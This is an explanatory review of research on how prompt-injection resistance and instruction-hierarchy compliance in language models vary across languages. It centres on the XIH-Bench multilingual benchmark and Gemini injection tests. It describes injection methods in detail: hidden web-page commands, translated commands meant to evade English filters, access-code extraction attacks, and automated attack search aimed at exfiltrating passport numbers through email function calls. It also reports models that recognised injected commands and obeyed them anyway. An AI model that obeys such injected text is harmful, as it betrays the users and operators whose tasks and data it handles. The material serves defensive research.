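# Why instruction-data boundaries are weaker in some languages than others

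## Instructions, data and language: what a model is asked to keep apart

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text from several sources at once. Some of it is instructions that the model should follow, either from the company that runs the application (the operator) or from the person using it. The rest, such as web pages, emails and search results, is data, which the model should use as information but not obey. The instruction-data boundary is the separation a model should keep between the two. Models sometimes fail to keep it, and how often they fail depends partly on the language of the text.

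Suppose a user asks an assistant, in English, to summarise an English web page. The page's owner has hidden a sentence in its code, out of human visitors' sight, telling AI systems to ignore their previous instructions and return fifty random numbers. A model that keeps the boundary between instructions and data writes the summary instead of printing the numbers. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-facing servers, and confirmed 15,387 commands aimed at AI systems. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, was the demand for random numbers. They then had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different commands. When the models received the pages as plain text, they followed the command in 3.9% of runs, and the small models did so in 8%.

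Translating the command into Hebrew or Swahili, with nothing else changed, might make the model obey it more often, less often or just as often. Some attackers evidently think translation helps. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 on hidden web text that repeats one command in languages including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, so that a translated copy might work where a filter blocks the English. Such cases look rare, as multilingual commands made up 2.1% of the persuasion and disguise techniques in Unit 42's data. They may be more common than they look, since Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrasings and acknowledge that they could have missed commands in other languages.

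### One sequence of tokens

Software joins instructions and data into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes one after another, so the model has no separate channels for them. OpenAI's harmony package does this for the company's gpt-oss models. In the package's example, one function call turns a system message, a developer's instruction to talk like a pirate, and a user's greeting into one list of tokens.

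Role tags are special tokens that mark a stretch of text as system, user, assistant or tool, so that the parts can be told apart. In the harmony format, a message consists of a start marker, the name of the role, a marker that opens the message, the text itself and an end marker, according to IBM's copy of the package's description. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a user tag should convey that the text comes from outside and needs a response, while a tool tag should convey that the model should take the content in but never obey it.

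Nothing in the model enforces that meaning. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats a form entry as a command. A language model has no such guarantee, because underneath "there is only ever 'next token'". David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed.

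A standard model does not distinguish instructions from data at the first step of its computation, where it looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that such a model has only one embedding per token. The token for "send" therefore gets the same vector whether the user typed it or a stranger put it in an email, and the model has to infer from context, including role tags, which "send" to act on. They propose encoding the difference in the vector itself. If $E_x$ is the embedding of token $x$, an instruction token keeps $E_x$ and a data token gets $R E_x$, where $R$ is a fixed rotation that turns the vector's coordinates, two at a time, by 90 degrees. The model can then use the vector to identify a token's role from the first layer.

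To test this, Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. Rotation raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models with standard embeddings, even though those models already had special tokens marking the boundaries between instructions and data. On one set of attacks hidden in text, rotation lowered the average attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction) from 14.7% to 4.9%. A rotated embedding gives the model better information about a token's role, but the model still has to learn how to use it.

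### The instruction hierarchy

Commercial developers mostly leave the architecture unchanged and train models to respect the tags, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes. The usual rule, from OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), is that system messages outrank user messages, which outrank the output of tools such as a web browser. A later OpenAI paper, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), adds a developer level between system and user.

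Rank matters only when instructions conflict. If the operator sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the two instructions are compatible and the model should switch to Spanish. If the user tells it to forget its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the request, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue. Wallace and colleagues used a simpler rule for web pages and tool results, where the model should ignore every instruction it finds.

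"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of examples used to teach a model which instructions take priority. For compatible instructions, a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, is split into pieces placed at different levels of the hierarchy, and the model is trained to answer as though it had received the whole request in one place. For conflicting instructions, the model is trained to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text. In one test, the system message asked for a Spanish translation of the user's text, which contained an order to output only a function call. GPT-3.5 Turbo printed the function call without the hierarchy training, but with it the model treated the order as data and translated it into Spanish.

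Some of this ranking develops without anyone intending it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) observes that in ordinary chat data the assistant almost always follows instructions in system messages, so a model that simply learns the patterns in this data will give system and user text more weight than tool text. Language matters here because these patterns can form only in the languages the data contain.

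The instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source alone. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) therefore conclude in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* that a model should respect the hierarchy equally well whatever languages the instructions are in.

The hierarchy is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in text the model reads so that the model departs from what the legitimate user or operator asked. In direct injection, the user types the instruction, for example to make a translation service do something else. In indirect injection, the instruction arrives in outside content, such as the demand for random numbers in the web page or, in David C's example, a sentence that a job applicant hides in a CV to make the recruiter's software approve it for interview.

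### Injection and jailbreaking

Much of the research on safety across languages concerns a different attack, the jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safety training should prevent, such as a phishing email. Wallace and colleagues note that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction; the problem is what the user wants.

The act requested in an injection may be harmless. Unit 42 found that the most common aim of the commands in its data, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce something irrelevant, for instance by adding a flan recipe to its answer. A user who wants a flan recipe should get one. The injected command is wrong only because it came from a web page, so a model could refuse every harmful request in every language and still follow every injection of this kind.

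So evidence about refusal carries over to injection only in part. Injected commands can themselves be harmful (Unit 42 also found orders to delete databases), and refusal training may catch those. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when it imitates a more privileged source, such as a system message. Wallace's team deliberately left jailbreaks out of their training data, yet resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, which suggests that learning to weigh sources helps with refusal. That result leaves open whether learning to refuse helps a model weigh sources, which is the question that matters here. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests in Swahili, that is a reason to test injected commands in Swahili, but it does not show that the model will follow more of them.

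### Training and four possible causes

Developers usually train a model in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. English usually takes the largest share, and Chinese developers add a lot of Chinese. Researchers call a language high-, mid- or low-resource depending on how much pretraining text is available in it. Instruction tuning follows, using examples that pair an instruction with a good response, and these examples cover fewer languages than the pretraining text. When Moon and colleagues chose languages for their tests, they started from the official support list of Llama 3, which was the shortest among the model families they studied and omits even Chinese.

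Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions from sources without authority. This training has the thinnest language coverage. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. Research on the instruction hierarchy is often similarly limited. For example, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a training set of system and user messages in English alone.

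If the boundary does vary with language, there are four obvious places to look for the cause.

Tokenisation is one possible cause. A tokeniser fitted mainly to English splits words in many other languages into more pieces. The average number of tokens per word is called fertility. A command in a high-fertility language reaches the model in fragments, and what the model learned about whole English words may not apply to them. If this is the cause, the boundary should be weaker in languages with higher fertility, even among languages that share an alphabet and have similar amounts of training text.

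Script is another possible explanation. If it matters, Spanish and German should behave much like English, while a Hindi command should have a different effect in Devanagari than in Latin letters. The direction of that difference is hard to predict, because an unfamiliar script could make the model less likely to recognise a command as an attack, or it could make the command stand out from the English text around it. Rewriting Hindi in Latin letters also changes its tokens, so that comparison alone cannot separate the effect of script from that of tokenisation.

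The more training a model has had in a language, the better it follows instructions in that language, including instructions it ought to ignore. Injected commands should therefore succeed most often in English and least often in low-resource languages. An English command on a web page should also override an operator's rule more easily when the rule is written in a low-resource language, because the model follows that rule less reliably.

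Another explanation is that safety training covers some languages and not others. On this account, the danger lies in languages that a model understands well but has seen no safety examples in, which are probably mid-resource languages. Adding safety examples in those languages should close the gap without any change in comprehension. How much coverage matters depends on how the model resists attacks. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that perceives the true source of a text from one that has memorised what attacks look like. Perception of source should survive translation, while a memory of English attack phrases may not. Recognising an attack does not guarantee resistance either. In six of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues, the model identified the injected instruction and complied anyway, in one case by switching to German. Coverage also concerns the filters that companies place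 around a model. Tests on a finished product cannot separate the effects of the filters from those of the model, and the Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both.

The four causes often occur together. A language with little text online tends to have high tokenizer fertility (many tokens per word) and no safety examples, and often a non-Latin script. A ranking of languages by attack success rate will therefore fit several explanations. To separate the causes, researchers need to compare languages that share some of them but not others, such as two languages with the same script but different amounts of training.

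### Comprehension, and which text to translate

A model that cannot understand an injected instruction will not follow it. A low attack success rate in some language can therefore mean either that the boundary between instructions and data is strong or that the model never understood the instruction. This ambiguity affects nearly every result on this subject.

Something similar happens within one language. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed 0.2% of commands when they received the full raw response from a web server, against 3.9% for plain text. But 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in errors because the input was too long for some models, so the team warns against reading the low figure as resistance. Across languages the failure is harder to spot, because the model still returns a fluent answer.

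Jailbreak research has run into the same ambiguity. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that process both images and text, reports that attacks on DeepSeek-VL2 succeeded 60.4% of the time at baseline and 10.3% of the time in Farsi. The paper suggests that the model may understand Farsi poorly or may tend to refuse unfamiliar input, but it does not establish which.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages. They found 22 that were less safe in English than in low-resource languages, including all 16 from the Grok family. To check whether Grok had simply failed to understand the requests in languages such as Bengali or Javanese, they had another model sort its replies into real responses and signs of incomprehension. Only 2.2% showed incomprehension, and attacks in English still succeeded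 6 to 9 percentage points more often than in any low-resource language. For recent commercial models and plainly worded requests, comprehension may explain less of the difference in safety between languages than one would fear.

That check works for jailbreaks because a confused reply looks different from a refusal. In an injection test, the right response to an injected command is to continue the task, and a model that did not understand the command will also continue. The natural control is to give the model the same command, in the same language, as a legitimate instruction from the user. If the model obeys the user but ignores the command in a web page, the boundary between instructions and data explains the difference. Zverev and colleagues already tested their rotated embeddings this way. Moon and colleagues' hierarchy compliance rate divides the task score with a conflicting lower-priority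 instruction present by the score without it. This corrects for a model's trouble with the legitimate instruction but does not measure how well it understands the conflicting one. They reduced the risk of misunderstanding by choosing mostly languages that the models officially support.

What a low rate means also depends on which text a study put into the other language.

| Text in the other language | Text left in English | Question the test answers |
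|---|---|---|
| The injected command | The legitimate instruction and the document | Does an outside command gain or lose force in that language? |
| The legitimate instruction | The injected command and the document | Does the user's or operator's authority weaken in that language? |
| The surrounding document | Both instructions | Does foreign text hide an English command or expose it? |
| Everything | Nothing | How well protected is someone who works entirely in that language? |

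The comprehension problem is worst in the first and last rows. It nearly disappears in the third, where the command stays in English. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false entries in an assistant's long-term memory, includes a test of this third kind, with documents in 20 languages and the attack text always in English. If the attack failed in that test, the reason could not be that the model knew too little Swahili to understand the command.

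The most common design in multilingual safety research is to translate the whole prompt, which cannot show which part made the difference. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into what the user wants done ("write a script") and the harmful content ("exploit vulnerabilities"). They then translated one part or the other inside an English sentence, so each pair of prompts made the same request in the same two languages. In an exploratory test on Mistral Small 4, the refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points depending on which part was in Spanish. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was under 2 points. The two parts differ in length, so the amount of Spanish changed along with its position, and findings about refusals apply only partly to prompt injection.

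## Conflicting instructions in six languages: the XIH-Bench experiment

XIH-Bench tests the instruction hierarchy across languages. Moon and colleagues give a model two contradictory instructions, one from a source with more authority than the other. Each instruction can be in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese, which makes 36 ordered language pairs. An English system message above a Hindi tool output is a different test from the same pair with the languages swapped. Each pair appears in three settings: system message over user message, system message over tool output, and user message over tool output.

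The 13 models come from five families: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, three Llama 3 models, two Qwen3 models and three Mistral models. All date from 2025 or earlier.

### Four kinds of conflict

In the Rule-Following part, the two instructions require incompatible formats, such as an answer in JSON and an answer in XML, and a program checks whether the model followed the higher-priority one. In Task-Execution, the higher-priority instruction is to translate a short passage into Korean, and the lower-priority one is to answer a question about it. The target language is always Korean because it is not closely related to any of the six languages. In Persona Injection, each instruction gives the model an identity, and GPT-5-mini judges which identity the model's self-introduction fits. In Safety, an attacker tries to persuade the model to stop guarding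 an access code.

The formatting rules and many of the attacks come from *IHEval* (2025), an English benchmark for the hierarchy. Moon and colleagues removed items that make no sense in other scripts, such as rules about capital letters, had GPT-5.2 translate the rest, and corrected recurring errors after a manual review. Task-Execution needed less translation because its passages come from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with parallel versions in many languages.

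Each combination of domain, setting and language pair has 100 items with the conflict and 100 without it, or 21,600 per domain. The safety domain has fewer conflict-free items because the lower-priority slot in those items holds only an access code, which isn't in any language. The total is 78,894 items.

XIH-Bench varies the language of both instructions, and the language of the material the model works on seems to change with that of the lower-priority instruction. With an English system message and no conflicting instruction, Llama-3.2-3B scored 66.4% when the lower-priority language was English and 46.5% when it was Hindi. Since there was no second instruction, the Hindi must have been elsewhere in the input, most likely in the passage or request the model had to process. A "Hindi tool output" in XIH-Bench is therefore probably Hindi throughout. The experiment does not separate the language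 of an injected command from the language of the document around it.

### The hierarchy compliance rate

As a formula, the hierarchy compliance rate (HCR) is:

$$\text{HCR} = \frac{\text{score with the conflicting instruction present}}{\text{score without it}}$$

With an English system message and a Hindi tool output, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 98.0% across the four domains without the conflict and 80.1% with it, so its HCR is 80.1 / 98.0, or 81.7%. With a Hindi system message and an English tool output, the scores were 85.1% and 52.0%, for an HCR of 61.1%. Dividing by the no-conflict score accounts for the 13 points that the model lost with a Hindi system message even when nothing contradicted it.

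The HCR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well the model did in absolute terms. In the system-over-tool setting, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 66.4% to 38.6% when both instructions were in English, an HCR of 58%, and from 43.1% to 33.9% when both were in Chinese, an HCR of about 79%. Chinese looks much safer by this ratio because the model's score started lower and had less room to fall, but an operator working in Chinese would have got the right result less often than one working in English.

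The ratio also does not show what the model did instead. In Task-Execution, any output that overlaps too little with the Korean reference translation counts as a failure, whether the model answered the injected question or translated badly. So an HCR of 60% does not mean the attack succeeded 40% of the time.

### Each language against itself

The cells where both instructions are in the same language come closest to showing whether the boundary holds as well for someone who works entirely in Hindi, with Hindi instructions and Hindi web pages, as it does in English. These are the averages that Moon and colleagues report for all 13 models, with a mean over the three settings added.

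| Language of both instructions | System over tool | System over user | User over tool | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.1% | 45.9% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| German | 56.1% | 46.3% | 59.1% | 53.8% |
| Hindi | 57.0% | 42.1% | 55.9% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 52.6% | 45.3% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| Spanish | 55.1% | 41.6% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| French | 53.9% | 42.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |

English and Hindi score about the same. Hindi ranks first of the six languages when a system message conflicts with a tool output, but fourth when the conflict is with a user message. Chinese scores lowest in both settings with tools, and Spanish scores lowest in the setting without them. The published averages have no margins of error, so differences of a point or two mean little. These results do not establish that the boundary is generally weaker in one of these languages than in another.

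The source of the conflicting text matters more than the language. Scores fall by 7 to 15 points in every language when that text comes from a user instead of a tool, although the system message has the highest priority in both cases. This fits the English-language results of *Control Illusion*, a study of six models by Eduard Hovy, Lea Frermann and others, which found that separating system from user messages did not establish a reliable order of priority, even in simple conflicts over formatting.

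Individual models are still weaker in some languages than others, but these differences cancel out in the average. When a system message was meant to override a user message, GPT-5-mini kept 73.5% of its score in English and 60.9% in Hindi. When a system message was meant to override a tool output, Mistral-Small kept 20.5% in English and 43.3% in Hindi. A company choosing a model for Hindi speakers would care far more about these numbers than the mean.

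All six languages also have a lot of text available, at least compared with Swahili or Javanese. The near-tie between English and Hindi is therefore weak evidence about languages that models handle badly.

### English over Hindi and Hindi over English

The differences grow once the two instructions are in different languages. Here the first language belongs to the higher-priority instruction.

| Languages | System over tool | System over user | User over tool |
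|---|---|---|---|
| English over English | 55.1% | 45.9% | 54.6% |
| English over Hindi | 65.6% | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Hindi over English | 51.1% | 41.0% | 59.7% |
| Hindi over Hindi | 57.0% | 42.1% | 55.9% |

Averaged over the settings, compliance among the 30 mixed-language pairs is highest when the higher-priority instruction is in English and the lower-priority one is in Hindi. It is lowest when those two languages are swapped. With a system message above a tool output, the swap lowers compliance by 14.5 points.

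Translating an attack therefore usually weakens it when the target's higher-priority instruction is in English. In that case, a lower-priority instruction in any of the other five languages did less damage than one in English, in all three settings. Translation may still help the multilingual attackers in Unit 42's data get past an English-only filter.

By contrast, when the system message was in Hindi, tool outputs in each of the other five languages did more damage than Hindi ones, and English outputs did the most. A Hindi-language assistant that browses the web would often encounter this problem, since so much of the web is in English. When the Hindi instruction came from a user instead, tool outputs in every other language did less damage than Hindi ones.

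The asymmetry holds for most of the 13 models. English is the strongest language in the higher position for seven of them and the hardest to override in the lower position for eight. Hindi is the easiest to override for six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the largest English advantage, with an average HCR of 71.0% when English is in the higher position and no more than 59.7% for any other language. For GPT-5-nano, by contrast, Hindi is the hardest to override. However, its scores in the tool settings also fell by more than 20 points with Hindi in the lower position and no conflict, so it may simply handle Hindi poorly.

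Moon and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how well a model follows instructions in each language. Following a language's instructions well helps when the model should obey them and hurts when it should ignore them. The scores from tests without conflicting instructions support this explanation. Given English material, Llama-3.1-70B scored 90.8% with an English system message and 81.2% with a Hindi one, while Mistral-Small scored 89.0% and 77.9%. These models follow Hindi instructions less well even when nothing conflicts with them. Benchmarks that use one instruction at a time would show this weakness in Hindi, but not that it also makes Hindi injections easier to resist.

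Research on mixed-language text is consistent with this. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) replaced some of the words in Arabic, German, French and Chinese reading and reasoning tests with English ones. This often raised scores, especially when a model was weak in the surrounding language, and otherwise rarely lowered them much. By analogy, an English command inside a Hindi conversation would remain nearly as effective. The analogy is loose because the study replaced words within a text rather than inserting whole instructions, and did not use Hindi as the surrounding language.

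Translation could produce some of the same pattern. Most of the English instructions are originals, and most of the others are GPT-5.2's translations of them. If translation slightly softened a command, the command would be weaker as the higher-priority instruction and easier to override as the lower-priority one, which is how the other languages compare with English. This is plausible because *IHEval* found that superficial features, such as how strictly an instruction is worded, easily sway how models settle a conflict. *A Fair Comparison without Translationese* (Enomoto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies found English instructions more effective even for tasks in other languages, and sets out to redo the comparison without the unnatural wording that translation leaves behind. XIH-Bench's Task-Execution results offer a partial check, because the passages there were not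 GPT-5.2's translations. English was still the hardest language to override, at 42.1%, and Hindi still the easiest, at 49.9%, so translation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Script does not explain the ranking well either. When the lower-priority instruction is in Chinese, it is nearly as hard to override as one in English in both settings with tools, while instructions in Spanish, French and German, which share the Latin alphabet with English, are easier to override. That ordering seems to follow the amount of training text more closely. Hindi differs from English in script, fertility and amount of training text, so English and Hindi, the most striking pair in the benchmark, are among the least useful for telling these causes apart.

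### Implicit authority

If a language is powerful because a model was trained heavily on it, the powerful language should differ between models. Moon and colleagues test for this by looking for "implicit authority", where instructions in a language are unusually effective in the higher position and unusually hard to override in the lower one. They find it for Chinese in Qwen3-30B, whose Chinese developer presents it as especially strong in Chinese, and for German, Spanish and French in Mistral-Small, whose French developer advertises native-level fluency in European languages. In Qwen3-30B, the HCR is 25.2% above the average of the other five languages when Chinese is in the higher position, and 6.0% below their average when it is in the lower one. In Mistral-Small, the HCR for the three European languages is 17.3% above that of the other languages, including English, in the higher position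 and 9.5% below it in the lower one.

These are relative changes on low scores. For Chinese in Qwen3-30B, they amount to 5.1 points in the higher position and 1.3 points in the lower.

The second half of the claim is also weaker than it looks. Qwen3-30B's HCR with Chinese in the lower position is 19.9%. The other languages average 21.2%, but Hindi, at 27.5%, pulls that figure up. Without Hindi, the average is 19.6%, and Chinese is no harder to override than the European languages. Hindi has the same effect in Mistral-Small, where its HCR is 46.0%. Without it, German, Spanish and French are slightly easier to override than English and Chinese. Both models do give extra weight to their favoured languages in the higher position, but those languages only appear hard to override because Hindi is so easy to override.

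The results for Llama-3.1-70B fit the theory less well. Chinese, which Llama does not officially support, is as expected the model's weakest language for the higher-priority instruction, with an HCR of 47.1%. But it is also by far the hardest language to override when used for the lower-priority instruction, with an HCR of 42.8%, while every other language is above 50%. If a model's strength in a language made that language both authoritative and hard to suppress, Chinese should have been easy to override. Chinese text may disrupt the model's work without the model obeying it, which HCR would not distinguish from obedience.

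In two smaller Mistral models, Ministral-14B and Ministral-8B, Chinese is the strongest language for the higher-priority instruction and the hardest to override when it is used for the lower-priority one. These models therefore show the full pattern of implicit authority for a language that Mistral doesn't advertise as a speciality. Moon and colleagues concluded that the pattern for Chinese appears only in Qwen3-30B, but they compared six representative models that included neither Ministral model. Training in a language probably does affect its authority, but a developer's description of its model is a poor guide to which language will have that authority.

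### The access-code test

The Safety domain resembles a real injection more than conflicting instructions about commas do. The higher-priority instruction contains a secret code and tells the model to write "Access Granted" only if someone supplies it. The lower-priority text is meant to make the model write the phrase without the code. The model passes if it does not write the phrase, reveal the code, or repeat much of its protected instructions. The phrase stays in English in every version so that the test can check for a single string, which means even the Hindi-against-Hindi trials contain a little English.

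For the six representative models, these are the average HCRs by language and position.

| Language | Guarding instruction | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.0% |
| German | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Hindi | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Chinese | 46.1% | 45.2% |
| Spanish | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| French | 45.5% | 49.1% |

The language of the attack hardly matters in this domain, except that attacks in Chinese do more damage. English and Hindi attacks are only 1.6 points apart, which gives an attacker little reason to prefer one to the other. In Rule-Following, the gap between English and Hindi in the lower position is 10.7 points, so much of the overall impression that Hindi instructions are easy to override comes from conflicts over formatting. The attack results are therefore better evidence about injected commands than XIH-Bench's headline averages.

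The language of the guarding instruction matters more, and Hindi scores highest. That advantage could be real, but it could also come from the comprehension problem. A model that misread a Hindi rule and never granted access would pass every attack. It would lose marks only in the conflict-free trials, for refusing someone who supplied the correct code. Both the passed attacks and the mistaken refusals would raise the ratio.

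### GPT-5 and the size of the model

Changing the language of either instruction had little effect on GPT-5. Its average HCR stayed between 96.1% and 98.4% across languages for the higher-level instruction, and between 96.6% and 97.7% for the lower-level one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out within two months of GPT-5, had a spread of 15.3 points between its strongest and weakest languages for the higher-level instruction, so the problem may not simply fade as models improve.

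Increasing model size alone does not reliably improve how models handle conflicting instructions. *IHEval* had already found this in English, and XIH-Bench extends the finding to six languages. Between Llama's 3-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, conflict-free scores rose a good deal while HCR stayed nearly flat. Qwen3-30B did worse than Qwen3-4B. HCR climbed steeply with size only in the GPT family. OpenAI explicitly trains its models on the hierarchy, as Wallace and colleagues described, and this training may contribute as much to GPT-5's scores as its size does.

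Scores near the ceiling still vary somewhat. GPT-5's HCR was about 96% when the system and user messages were both in Chinese or both in Spanish. It fell to 88.8% with a Chinese system message and a Spanish user message, and to 89.4% with the languages swapped.

### The Language Boundary Effect

That last result is unusual. Moon and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 models followed the hierarchy more often when the two instructions were in different languages, by 3.0 points on average. They call this the Language Boundary Effect.

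Some of the mixed pairs benefit from having a strong language on top, so a fair estimate has to remove that advantage. Suppose that the HCR for language $i$ over language $j$ is a general average $m$, plus an amount $a_i$ for the strength of the upper language, plus an amount $b_j$ for how easily the lower one gives way, plus a bonus $d$ if the languages differ. Then for English (E) and Hindi (H):

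$$\frac{\text{HCR}_{EH} + \text{HCR}_{HE}}{2} - \frac{\text{HCR}_{EE} + \text{HCR}_{HH}}{2} = d$$

In both the mixed and matched averages, each of the two languages appears once as the higher-priority instruction and once as the lower-priority one, so the $a$ and $b$ terms cancel. In the user-over-tool setting, English and Hindi average 62.2% when mixed and 55.3% when matched, so $d$ is about 7 points. Over all three settings, $d$ for this pair is 4.0 points, the largest of any pair. It is positive for all 15 pairs, and the smallest value is 2.2 points, for English with Chinese and for Hindi with Chinese.

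The effect is consistent across pairs but varies widely between settings. It is about 1.3 points for system over tool and 1.6 for system over user, but 6.2 for user over tool. In an extreme case, Mistral-Small kept 14.3% of its score when an English user request conflicted with an English tool output, but 57.6% when the tool output was in Hindi. The user-over-tool setting most resembles indirect injection, so the effect is largest where it would be most useful.

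To check the result item by item, Moon and colleagues also matched each conflict trial to its conflict-free counterpart and calculated how far the score dropped. In a regression that controlled for the upper language, lower language, model, setting and domain, the drop was 2.37 points smaller when the languages differed (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 2.75). They excluded safety from this regression because its conflict-free trials do not vary the lower language. A separate analysis of the safety conflict scores found an advantage of 1.28 points when the languages differed.

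The adjusted effect was 4.08 points in Rule-Following and 3.13 in Task-Execution, but indistinguishable from zero in Persona Injection. Among the model families, it ranged from 4.80 points for Mistral to 0.28 for GPT, and the GPT effect was not statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that GPT models score so close to the ceiling that they have little room to gain. That cannot account for the results of GPT-5, the most robust model in the study, when a system message took priority over a user message. In that setting, a change of language was, if anything, a slight hindrance, with HCR averaging 96.2% for matching languages and 93.4% for different ones.

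### Why a change of language might help

Moon and colleagues suggest that using different languages for the two instructions helps the model tell their sources apart. Earlier research found that multilingual models process languages in partly separate ways internally, so instructions in different languages may interfere with each other less. Moon and colleagues compare this to Instructional Segment Embedding, a method that builds the distinction between system, user and data text into the model's input, as Zverev and colleagues' rotated embeddings do. On this view, a switch from English to Hindi works as an accidental role tag. This would explain why the effect is largest in the Mistral models, which follow the instruction hierarchy poorly, and close to zero in the GPT models, which can presumably rely on the real tags. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hypothesis and that their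 experiment does not isolate any mechanism.

A change of language made no measurable difference to how well the model kept its assigned persona. This fits less well with the idea that the change signals a second speaker, because such a signal should help the model keep its persona at least as much as it helps with JSON.

Poor understanding of some languages can't by itself explain why models ignore instructions in them, because the calculation above cancels out any general weakness in Hindi or Chinese. It remains possible that a model understands both languages but has trouble using a text in one while working in the other. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) found signs of this in question answering. Its questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, each assigned one of 24 languages at random. Three answering systems scored 10 to 16 points lower when none of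 the evidence was in the language of the question than when some of it was. A system that only had to pick out the relevant sentences lost less than 2 points. If instructions behave like evidence, a model could recognize a command in another language and still be less likely to act on it.

That evidence is limited because it compares different questions rather than versions of the same question. The answering systems in Barati and colleagues' tests did worst, by 12 to 24 points, when the evidence was in a different script, so a boundary effect with the same cause should be largest between languages with different scripts. In XIH-Bench, however, English with Chinese and Hindi with Chinese have the smallest effects of the 15 pairs, although both pairs cross scripts. Spanish with French has a larger effect, even though the two languages are closely related and share a script.

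The explanation that deserves more attention is that models prefer text in the language of the task, whoever wrote it. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They altered the English article to contradict the other on a single fact, chosen to be too recent for the models to have learned. They then asked the same question in each of the two languages without changing the articles. The models tended to answer from whichever article matched the language of the question.

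Neither article had authority over the other, so this preference has nothing to do with rank. It could still produce a Language Boundary Effect on its own. If the higher-priority instruction sets the language of the task, the model would give less weight to a contradiction in another language. It would then appear to respect the hierarchy even if it were responding only to language and not to priority.

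The fit is imperfect. In XIH-Bench, the passage to be processed seems to share the language of the lower-priority instruction, which gives the model a reason to treat that language as the task's own. Ki and colleagues studied conflicting facts, and a model may choose between conflicting instructions differently. One test would keep an English user request and a Hindi injected command fixed and change only the language of the document around the command. This test would not by itself distinguish the two explanations, because both predict better resistance in an English document. If the model uses language to separate sources, the Hindi command should stand out in an English document and be easier to resist. If the model favours the language of the task, a Hindi document should make the command more persuasive by shifting that language towards Hindi.

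Reversing the ranks would make the test more informative. Suppose the system message is in Hindi, and the user's request, the document and the injected command are all in English. The system message should stand out and keep its authority if the model separates instructions by language, but lose authority to the English command if the model prefers the language of the task. Hindi system messages did poorly against English tool outputs, which weakly supports the second prediction, but Hindi's general weakness in the higher position could explain that result just as well. A cleaner test would use two languages of similar strength, such as German and French, and add linear probes to check whether the model assigns the injected text to a different role when its language changes.

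## Translating the injected instruction: tests on Gemini and on automated paper review

XIH-Bench probably changed the language of the injected command and the surrounding document together. Two other studies translated only the attacker's text. Google DeepMind took attacks that worked on its Gemini model in English and translated them into four other languages. Three researchers in Greece and Switzerland hid the same command, in four languages, in machine-learning papers that a model then reviewed.

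English attacks did best in both studies, but neither result is strong evidence that the boundary between instructions and data is weakest in English. The Gemini result is roughly what one would see if language made no difference, and the paper-review result probably has more to do with what the model could understand.

### The attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes tests in which Gemini works as an assistant with access to a user's email or calendar. The conversation already contains a private detail, such as a passport number. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which contains an injected command to send that detail to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working call to the email function with the correct detail and the attacker's address. If Gemini only writes the call out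 as ordinary text, the attack fails.

The team mostly used software to search for attacks. The translation test used Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one model writes candidate attacks, the software tries them on Gemini and measures how close each response comes to the desired function call, and the search develops the promising candidates further. Each search produced fewer than 20 attacks, which the team tested on 500 conversations that the search had not used. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against injection, the best TAP attack targeting passport numbers succeeded in 94.8% to 100% of conversations, depending on the scenario.

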